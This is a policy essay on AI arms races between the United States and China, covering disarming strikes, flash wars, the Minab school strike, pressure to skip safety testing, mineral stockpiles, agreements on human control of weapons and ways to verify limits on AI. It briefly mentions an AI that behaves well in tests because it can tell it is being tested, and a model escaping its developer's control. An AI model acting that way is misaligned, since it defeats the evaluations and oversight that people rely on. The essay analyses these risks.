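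The political scientist James Fearon doubts that an AI lead could be decisive. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI is very unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. Submarines, mobile launchers and decoys make this an enormous task, and nobody can rehearse it. If AI gave an attacker a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even perfect missile defence wouldn't stop somebody from smuggling a bomb into a port.

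If Fearon is right, *L* is much smaller than frightened officials suppose, and an attack makes no sense. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers' tendency to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may protect them for now. That protection would fail when it mattered most, if a government had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

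### Deciding too fast in a crisis

A war could also start without anyone planning it. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, describes a "flash war" in the same RAND collection. He compares it to the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped cause a plunge in American share prices, which recovered within the hour. In a flash war, the two sides' automated systems would react to each other so quickly that the fighting would escalate before any leader understood it. Stock exchanges can limit the damage from a crash by halting trading and cancelling bad trades, but a missile strike can't be undone.

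No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes from near misses. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. He judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and correctly reported a false alarm.

Those minutes matter because officials need time to find independent evidence that could correct a false alarm, which is most dangerous when they are already frightened. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 10 million, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, officials might put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000, and they would then judge the same alarm about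 99 percent likely to be real.

Nuclear command is the difficult case because a mistake would be irreversible and a leader may have only minutes to respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think a weak state that is falling further behind its rivals might find automation attractive again. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will decide whether to launch. But if a president has only five minutes and an AI-written summary to go on, human control over that decision is fairly limited.

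The best objection is that nuclear states don't need to respond quickly. A government that is confident its submarines would survive an attack can wait out an alarm and retaliate later if the attack is real. AI adds to the danger mainly if it undermines that confidence, and Fearon expects governments to respond with more decoys, better-hidden weapons and stricter separation of nuclear systems from outside networks. These measures may lag behind AI, because they take years and a new model can appear in months.

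Sarah Kreps, who opens the collection, argues that AI could make crises safer. She thinks states stumble into war because they misread each other, and that artificial general intelligence could show leaders how a rival is likely to interpret a blockade or a troop movement. On this view, the dangerous period is the uncertain one before such AI arrives, so it is better to get through it quickly. Her argument assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got, but states that race have strong reasons for secrecy. It therefore supports fast, visible progress rather than a race.

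### Cutting safety to save time

A developer that is ahead by a few weeks can lose its lead by spending those weeks on tests. In "Racing to the Precipice", rivals accept a high risk of disaster for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would also divert researchers from safety work, discourage the United States and China from sharing results, and lead to secrecy that hides problems.

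The clearest official statement that speed takes priority is in Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, which says the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," as quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. The strategy gives its leading projects six months to show users a first demonstration and requires monthly progress reports. Hegseth also told officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI. He said that barriers in testing and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

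An official who has to report deployment speed every month, and has no comparable figure for reliability, will probably favour speed. But the statement does not show that anybody has skipped a particular test. Some delays in military procurement have little to do with safety, and Hegseth also listed contracting and data sharing among the barriers. Trump's national security memo on AI also counters the pressure for speed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the memo requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and makes proof of this part of the supplier's contract. Whether that requirement holds will depend on what happens when a supplier misses the standard and a commander wants the system anyway.

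The evidence of corner-cutting is better for companies. Brundage reports that outside testers used to get access to some models months before release, but by 2025 they often had only days or weeks. He grants that this was partly because companies had become better at testing. But companies were also releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found, including a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the time all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. This pressure came from commercial competition, and an arms race would add to it.

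Soldiers have good reason to distrust weapons that don't work. A drone that misidentifies its own side's vehicles, for example, will soon lose the support of the soldiers who work near it. That should restrain armed forces from deploying obviously unreliable systems. It gives less protection against faults that appear only in unusual conditions, or against an AI that behaves well in tests because it can tell that it is being tested.

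### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 children died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

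The American government had not officially accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike by September, when The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) described changes to targeting procedures. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had not published the findings by late October.

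AI's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that the Maven system had recommended the site as a target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the unpublished review, in which officials involved blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline is misleading because it mentions only the last of these causes. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but that is his opinion rather than a finding.

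Even if Petraeus is right, it matters how much time the human had to check each target. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the armed forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a careful check of each target took three hours, checking 1,000 targets would take 3,000 hours, or 125 analysts working for all 24 hours. If even 1 percent of the targets were wrong, ten strikes that day would have been wrong.

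But planners usually prepare the targets for the first day of a war in advance, so we can't tell from the pace of the strikes how long anyone spent on this one. Old data can also cause deaths when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had recorded the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch the mistake were out of date.

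An investigator could blame haste only by showing that someone skipped a check to save time and that the check would have found the school. The dates of the satellite images, the record of when the site became a target, and the time each reviewer spent on it would probably show whether this happened. The case is even weaker evidence about arms races, because nobody has shown that competition with China led to the strike. For now, it is evidence that AI lets an armed force strike much faster than people can check by hand, and that a final human decision is not a sufficient safeguard. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify its intelligence.

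### Smaller wars as testing grounds

The war with Iran also showed other armed forces what AI-supported targeting can do. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue that researchers have neglected conflicts like this one, where at least one side is not a great power. These wars let states test military AI and show rivals what works, which can speed up an arms race. They also spread skills to other armies, militias and criminals.

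In Mexico, cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, though the attacks were rising long before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues note that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread so far.

A small war could also draw in the great powers directly. One of the paper's two models estimates this risk by multiplying four quantities: the rate of small wars, the share in which great powers back opposite sides, the share of those that start to escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody manages to stop. The paper gives no numbers for the model, so the ones here are invented. With 60 small wars a year, 5 percent involvement, 2 percent escalation and a 90 percent chance of stopping an escalation, the result is 0.006 great-power wars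 a year. If faster weapons cut the chance of stopping an escalation from 90 to 80 percent, the risk doubles, because the failure rate rises from 10 to 20 percent. When crisis diplomacy nearly always works, even a small drop in its success rate can therefore add a lot of risk.

Kempkey and colleagues think more small wars would probably raise the risk of a great-power war, but they don't estimate by how much. They consider the link between small wars and losing control of AI much more speculative, since it requires smaller states or armed groups to obtain very capable systems. Testing weapons in public could even have a calming effect. A rival that has watched a weapon fail in another country's war has less reason to fear it, and one that has watched cheap drones stop an armoured attack may be more reluctant to invade.

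### One side wins

A country that wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a war might be able to impose its will on every other country, with nobody able to resist or remove it. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which makes those years a partial test of what a lead in AI could achieve. It could not prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin, though it had few bombs and little wish to use them. The monopoly also ended sooner than General Groves had predicted. AI may spread faster still, since spies can copy a model much more easily than a uranium plant.

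Fearon adds that inventions do not turn into power by themselves. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. A rival with nuclear weapons also remains too dangerous to invade. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by the United States.

This is a good answer to the fear of world conquest, but it doesn't address someone seizing power within a country. A dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that could do those jobs might obey whoever controlled them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a head of state or the leader of an AI company could build an AI workforce loyal to one person. Other countries' nuclear weapons would not prevent this, and the country's own nuclear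 weapons, if it had them, might deter others from intervening.

Such a coup has no precedent, and whether it is possible depends on machines doing many physical jobs that they can't yet do reliably. A race would still make it easier, because secrecy and emergency powers leave decisions to fewer people, and those who object to a project can be accused of helping the enemy. An American who fears Chinese domination therefore has a reason to care who would be in control if America won.

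### The case for racing

Supporters of racing start from the danger of losing. In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that technological inferiority is the greatest risk and that being first is the best deterrent. On this view, if AI turns out to be decisive, a country that waited for the right laws would have no second chance, while a country that raced unnecessarily would have spent some money and taken some avoidable risks.

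Those who favour arming can point to the 1930s. Hitler hoped that Britain and France would not respond to German rearmament, and they began to respond seriously only in 1935 and 1936. Many historians think they should have armed sooner. Spencer-Churchill (2021), in *Embrace the Arms Race in Asia*, goes further and denies that arms races cause wars. Statistical studies haven't disproved this, because they can't separate the effect of arming from the effect of the conflicts that made states arm. Benmelech and Monteiro's results slightly favour deterrence.

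The second argument is about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. A country that is only a week ahead can't stop for a month without losing its lead. The leader could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. If the rival is reckless and will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, holding back would mean that the less careful side gets there first.

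The argument against unilateral restraint is serious, but much of it depends on whether the rival really is racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and think American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Public evidence is a weak guide to whether a secret programme exists, but most supporters of racing have no other evidence.

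The lead also has to be long enough for the leader to pause and solve an alignment problem. DeepSeek took about four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model. If that is typical, the leader could pause for at most four months before losing its lead, and nobody knows whether that is long enough. The leader would also have to be willing to pause. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would be, and no government has committed in advance to stopping at a particular point.

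The two benefits also conflict. A lead large enough to deter any attack, or to force China to accept American rules, is also most likely to frighten China into sabotage or a preventive attack. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does nothing as the lead grows. A smaller lead is less frightening but gives the United States less time.

A country can widen its lead without cutting its own safety work. It can protect its models from theft, build more power stations, or restrict chip sales to the rival. Preventing theft is probably the best option, because it widens the lead without making any model more dangerous and provokes the rival less than restricting chip sales would. Brundage reported in 2025 that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled government hackers. If a country skips tests to gain a month and a rival then copies the finished model, the country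 has taken on extra risk without keeping its lead.

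## Choosing measures that slow escalation

A measure meant to slow escalation should make a state less vulnerable without giving its rival a new reason to arm. If the measure is an agreement, each side needs a way to check that the other is complying. Governments can build stockpiles and refineries without anyone else's consent, but stockpiling may look hostile and refineries may take years to build. Limits on AI would address the danger more directly, but compliance with some limits is almost impossible to check.

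### How large a stockpile has to be

Japan's two-year supply of oil did not keep it from war in 1941. A stockpile reassures a government only if it lasts until new supplies arrive. During an embargo it lasts for

stock ÷ (yearly use − yearly supply from elsewhere)

Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of a metal a year and could still buy 40 tonnes from other suppliers. A stock of 120 tonnes would last two years, but most new American and allied projects will not reach full scale before about 2035. Supply would grow in the meantime, though. If it rose steadily from 40 tonnes a year in 2027 to 100 in 2035, the total shortfall would be

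½ × 60 × 8 = 240 tonnes

A supply equal to about two and a half years of normal use would therefore cover the whole period, even if the embargo began at once and never ended. If the projects finished two years late, the country would need 300 tonnes.

Stockpiling is affordable for the minor metals. American manufacturers use 19 tonnes of gallium metal a year. Enough to last eight years with no other supply would cost about $91 million at the 2025 import price of roughly $600 a kilogram, which is around the price of one F-35 fighter. So large an order would push the gallium price up, though. The stock also has to be in a usable form, such as wafers or finished magnets.

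Before 2035, American buyers will depend on Chinese licences through at least two presidential elections, and a new administration or Congress could cut the loans that sustain alternatives to Chinese supply. Beijing also has a reason to use its leverage before it shrinks. A stockpile can shorten this period of exposure because a government can build one much faster than it can develop a new industry.

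### How the rival sees it

Stockpiles that help a country survive an embargo give it less reason to panic, but they also mean it has less to lose from starting a war. Americans worry about this when China stockpiles. In June 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing on China's stockpiling and mobilisation "for competition and conflict". A Chinese officer could describe Project Vault, the American stockpile of critical minerals, the same way.

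A stockpile's size is one clue to its purpose. The Pentagon's $48.7 billion request for minerals in 2027 is over 50 times the IEA's estimate of the annual cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials. The request covers many more materials, but suspicious observers in Beijing may still wonder what else the stockpile is for. Washington could ease such suspicion by publishing its totals and tying them to normal consumption, but it has stopped reporting whether it holds any gallium.

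China may also object to a stockpile simply because it weakens an embargo. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had warned foreign companies not to stockpile rare earths. An objection to losing leverage doesn't show that China fears an attack, and a government that avoided everything its rival disliked would have to stay vulnerable.

### Refineries and recycling

New refineries take time to build, but they reduce vulnerability for longer than a stockpile does. In June 2026 the Pentagon lent a rare-earth refiner $500 million as part of an initiative of roughly $1 billion (Stutt, 2026, *Rare-earth refiner gets $500M loan from Pentagon to build ‘Freedom Facility’*). Refineries are also poor evidence of a plan to attack, since satellites can see them and carmakers buy much of what they produce.

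Recycling should alarm a rival least of all, but it can't supply a fast-growing market on its own. Recyclers can recover only what manufacturers used years ago. If demand grows at a rate *g* and products last *L* years, perfect recycling would meet this share of today's demand:

1 ÷ (1 + *g*)^*L*

Demand for magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015, growing about 7 percent a year. At that rate, recycling every magnet from servers that last five years would meet 71 percent of current demand for those magnets. For cars and wind turbines that last 15 years, it would meet 36 percent. In practice, recyclers recover far less. Recycling would be more useful in an embargo, when a government could direct the recovered metal to the few factories that needed it most.

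### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, and India joined in February 2026. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands signed in June, bringing the number of supporting countries to more than 20, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), by the news agency IANS. A European Commission spokesman announced the same day that the European Union had joined, according to RIA Novosti's *Евросоюз присоединился к проекту Pax Silica, заявили в Еврокомиссии* (2026).

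The funding is small so far. Washington committed $50 million in foreign assistance at the June summit, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $60 billion that the IEA estimates new sources of magnet rare earths would cost over ten years. The summit also introduced Pax Pass, a platform to help valuable AI goods move between members, and a training programme with Stanford University. These may make it easier to trade and hire engineers, but they don't increase the supply of metal. Members still depend on national loans and private investors to fund mines and refineries.

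Oil offers a model for a more useful measure. After the 1973 oil embargo, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to hold emergency stocks, now equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which they can release together. If Pax Silica's members had a similar duty to stockpile minerals, they could protect a member that China had singled out. Japan is an obvious candidate for this protection. According to Seth, it still faced shortages after the US-Chinese truce of October 2025.

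Beijing can reasonably see the coalition as a bloc built to exclude it, although China's export controls helped persuade the members to join. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told Seth that the controls had "really put on alert" America's allies. Helberg also used the June summit to promote a declaration that favours growth over restrictions on AI. The coalition began by protecting mineral supplies, but it may therefore also make its members less willing to limit AI.

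### Trade as a restraint

If each country can hurt the other by cutting off trade, both have a reason to hold back. The Busan truce, in which both governments suspended new restrictions, looks like an example. Trade also gives officials a reason to keep meeting, and buying from a rival costs less than duplicating its industry.

The same dependence gives suppliers a way to coerce buyers. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas in 2021. German leaders had long hoped that this trade would restrain Moscow, but Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and then cut deliveries to put pressure on Europe. Germany got through the winter by importing gas from elsewhere and using less, and Russia lost most of a valuable market.

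The restraint can also disappear when only one side becomes self-sufficient. Suppose an embargo would win a government concessions worth 4 and cost it 1 in lost sales. If the target's retaliation would do the government 10 in damage, it would hold back. If the government then secured other supplies, so that retaliation would do only 2 in damage, the embargo would be worth 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, and the government might impose it. The United States and China are both reducing their dependence on each other. Lawder and Chiacu report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could legally buy, because they were trying to build up their own chip supply.

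Bessent says Washington wants to "de-risk" without decoupling. The safest way to do that would be to keep buying from China while holding enough stock to survive an embargo. China would still earn money from exports, and American factories would not shut within weeks if China stopped exporting.

### Human control of weapons

Governments readily promise that AI will not launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, and President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over such decisions in 2024. But nuclear-armed states have made no formal commitment to renounce AI launch decisions, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic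 forces, also expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November goes beyond nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. Bessent first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then spoke only of "major" military operations. The broad version would rule out automatic modes that navies already use to shoot down incoming missiles, so the leaders more likely meant the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

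Even a precise pledge would let an officer approve targets without checking them. A rule that set a minimum time for review, or required a second source before anyone acted on an AI warning, would restrain commanders more, but it would also put them at a greater disadvantage in a fast battle.

Perry World House thinks AI and nuclear weapons may be a promising area for agreements. It argues that people overstate the problem of fast-moving technology, since armed forces absorb new tools slowly and an agreement could govern them for years. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models weakens this argument for office and planning software. The argument still seems sound for nuclear command, where officers have good reason to be cautious.

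#### Autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In October 2026 seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On October 29, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

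The CCW conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21, gave government experts until 2028 to draft "an international instrument" and left states to decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this weaker outcome mainly to the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome, but the Swiss chair called it a significant step forward.

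Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* slightly overstates the support, because the campaign's count, according to Jurist, includes states that are only open to negotiating one. Those states could write a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might shape what the public finds acceptable, but it would not bind the armies most likely to enter an arms race.

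China has supported a ban for years, but only on a narrow category of autonomous weapons. In its 2022 paper for the CCW, it describes an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can teach itself to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, the ban would cover practically nothing an army would want to buy.

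### Slowing AI development

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a slowdown and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

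The cost of the wait depends on how useful the new model is for research. If it would make the work *s* times as fast, the company loses

days of waiting × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

Suppose a company had to wait 90 days before using a new model in its research. If the model made research 50 percent faster, the wait would set the company back 30 days. If it made research ten times as fast, the setback would be 81 days. With a lead of about four months, like OpenAI's over DeepSeek, the United States could accept the first delay. The second would use up two thirds of that lead, and the next generation of models would require another wait. The rule therefore causes the least delay for models that speed up research only a little, where it also matters least.

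#### Would it help China?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence make this objection more bluntly. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the chief executive of China's Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after a public call for a prohibition.

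The objection is strong against an indefinite American pause with no Chinese commitment. It is weaker against better security, which need not slow a company down. It also applies differently to an agreement that binds both countries, though someone would have to verify compliance. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have both suggested giving up part of an American lead for safety research, and in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) Amodei argued that chip controls could provide that lead. Beijing would probably see this approach as an attempt to hold China back rather than as restraint.

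#### Would it protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Safety rules can favour large companies because many of the costs are fixed. If evaluators and paperwork cost $100 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend all of it.

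Amodei's plan reduces this problem by covering only frontier developers, so a small company could ignore it until it had a very powerful model. But a newcomer would then face the full cost just as it began to threaten the incumbents. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call. Their support shows that people outside Anthropic share the concern, but it doesn't address Sacks's objection, because they all run incumbents too. A public evaluator that small companies could use for free would address it better.

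Lawmakers also have to define "frontier". A threshold based on training compute would miss many models, since Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Measured capability would be a fairer basis, but it would be harder to apply before training, when nobody knows how capable the model will be.

### What China has proposed, and where the talks stand

China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, in July 2025. Both emphasise safety and a larger role for developing countries. They also serve China's interests, because its companies would benefit from wider access to technology and a weaker case for American chip controls.

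The talks with Washington accelerated in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations. A few days later, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese summary described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

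The visit produced two agreements on AI. The governments would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with a round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China had promised in May to address American concerns about minerals, and the White House now spoke of returning shipments to "appropriate levels", again without giving a figure.

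By November 11, Bessent was saying the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither side has published any results. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

An AI crisis channel between governments needs people on duty at both ends and a list of events they must report, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. Having a telephone link does not guarantee that the other side will answer, as China's defence minister showed when he refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An AI channel does little to reduce vulnerability in normal times, but it is cheap, threatens nobody and could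 prevent each side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

A wider agreement looks distant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for cooperation on its security risks. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What inspectors could check

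| What an agreement might limit | How to check it | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory records, serial numbers, random inspections | Smuggle chips or hide old ones |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, grid connections, site visits | Use many small sites or rent abroad |
| Large training runs | Power use, records stored on the chips | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| Algorithms | Interviews and published research | Keep the method secret |
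| Autonomy in weapons | Design reviews, tests, logs after an attack | Change the software after inspection |

Chips are the best place to start, because few factories can make the most advanced ones. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the training run. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run and check the results against the snapshots.

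Inspectors could check a random sample of racks instead of every chip. If a developer used 2 percent of its racks for forbidden training, checking 150 at random would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. But the sample would include only racks the developer has declared, so it would miss smuggled chips in an undeclared building.

Satellites and electricity records can help find such buildings, since a cluster of 100,000 H100 processors would draw about 140 megawatts. But power use doesn't show what the chips are doing. A company could train a model in the same building where it answers customers' questions, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days needs only about 40 megawatts.

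Better algorithms make cheating easier every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold annually, a model that takes 29,000 H100s today will need about 800 in two years, drawing around 1.1 megawatts. A foreign data centre can now rent close to that much compute to Chinese companies without a licence. A limit on chips can therefore delay the first model with a dangerous ability, but it can't permanently stop others from building one. Inspectors would also have to lower the threshold every year, which would bring more ordinary businesses under the rules.

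Weapons software is harder still to inspect. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to count missiles and warheads, but a drone that waits for a human command may look identical to one that picks its own targets, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Inspectors could learn more if the army handed over sealed logs after a suspicious strike. Governments could also limit things that are visible, such as the size of a drone swarm or where it may operate.

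Monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that help the other side to attack, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A foreign inspector in a data centre could learn how to sabotage it or steal a model. Devices that report only whether a rule has been broken would reduce this risk, but both governments would have to trust the hardware. An agreement to exchange chip counts and visit a few large sites is more realistic than a treaty covering all of AI.

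### Who pays when defence and AI come first

Measures that reassure officials in Washington or Brussels can shift harm to people who live near mines. Mining and refining produce acid, dust and sometimes radioactive waste. Much of the world's dysprosium and terbium comes from Myanmar, where miners inject chemicals into hillsides to wash out the metals. In 2025 Thai officials found unsafe levels of arsenic in the Kok River, which flows past new rare-earth and gold mines in Myanmar before it enters Thailand.

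Lehnen and Cotula (2026) warn in *Energy-defence-AI convergence spurs demand for critical minerals* that "urgency" can weaken environmental and legal protections. They also find that international guidance on fair mining focuses on the energy transition and that no comparable guidance covers demand from AI and defence, although a mine does the same damage whoever buys the metal. Rosete (2026) reports in *Critical minerals policy framework linked to Pax Silica?* that critics in the Philippines suspect a presidential order on critical minerals is meant to assure investors that the country can meet Pax Silica's needs.

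Stockpiles also compete with clean energy for minerals. The American government sought 7,500 tonnes of cobalt and 49,400 tonnes of graphite for its defence stockpile, though it cancelled its first cobalt tender in October 2025. Lehnen and Cotula say these quantities could have gone into about 100,000 electric buses, which works out at 75 kilograms of cobalt and 494 of graphite per bus. The comparison is fair for graphite, but many electric buses use batteries without cobalt. The quantities are also only about 3 percent of one year's world mining of each material, so a stockpile built up slowly would do little to delay the buses.

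Of the EU's 47 strategic mineral projects at home, 45 involve minerals linked to defence, according to the same paper. Officials can therefore easily present a mine as a security project, but armies won't necessarily use most of its output, since these minerals also go into cars and power lines. AI uses a small share of most of them. It competes more seriously for electricity, and for the transformers and grid connections that wind and solar farms also need. Data centres could use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, as much as Japan uses now. If governments connect them to the grid first, some clean power projects will have to wait.

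Skipping consultation may not save time. Panama's government approved a new contract for the Cobre Panamá copper mine in October 2023, and huge protests followed. Within weeks, the Supreme Court struck down the contract and the mine, which had produced more than 1 percent of the world's copper, shut down. Companies that share revenue with local people and pay for clean water spend more at the start, but this may help keep a mine open long enough to supply a refinery meant to end dependence on China in 2035.
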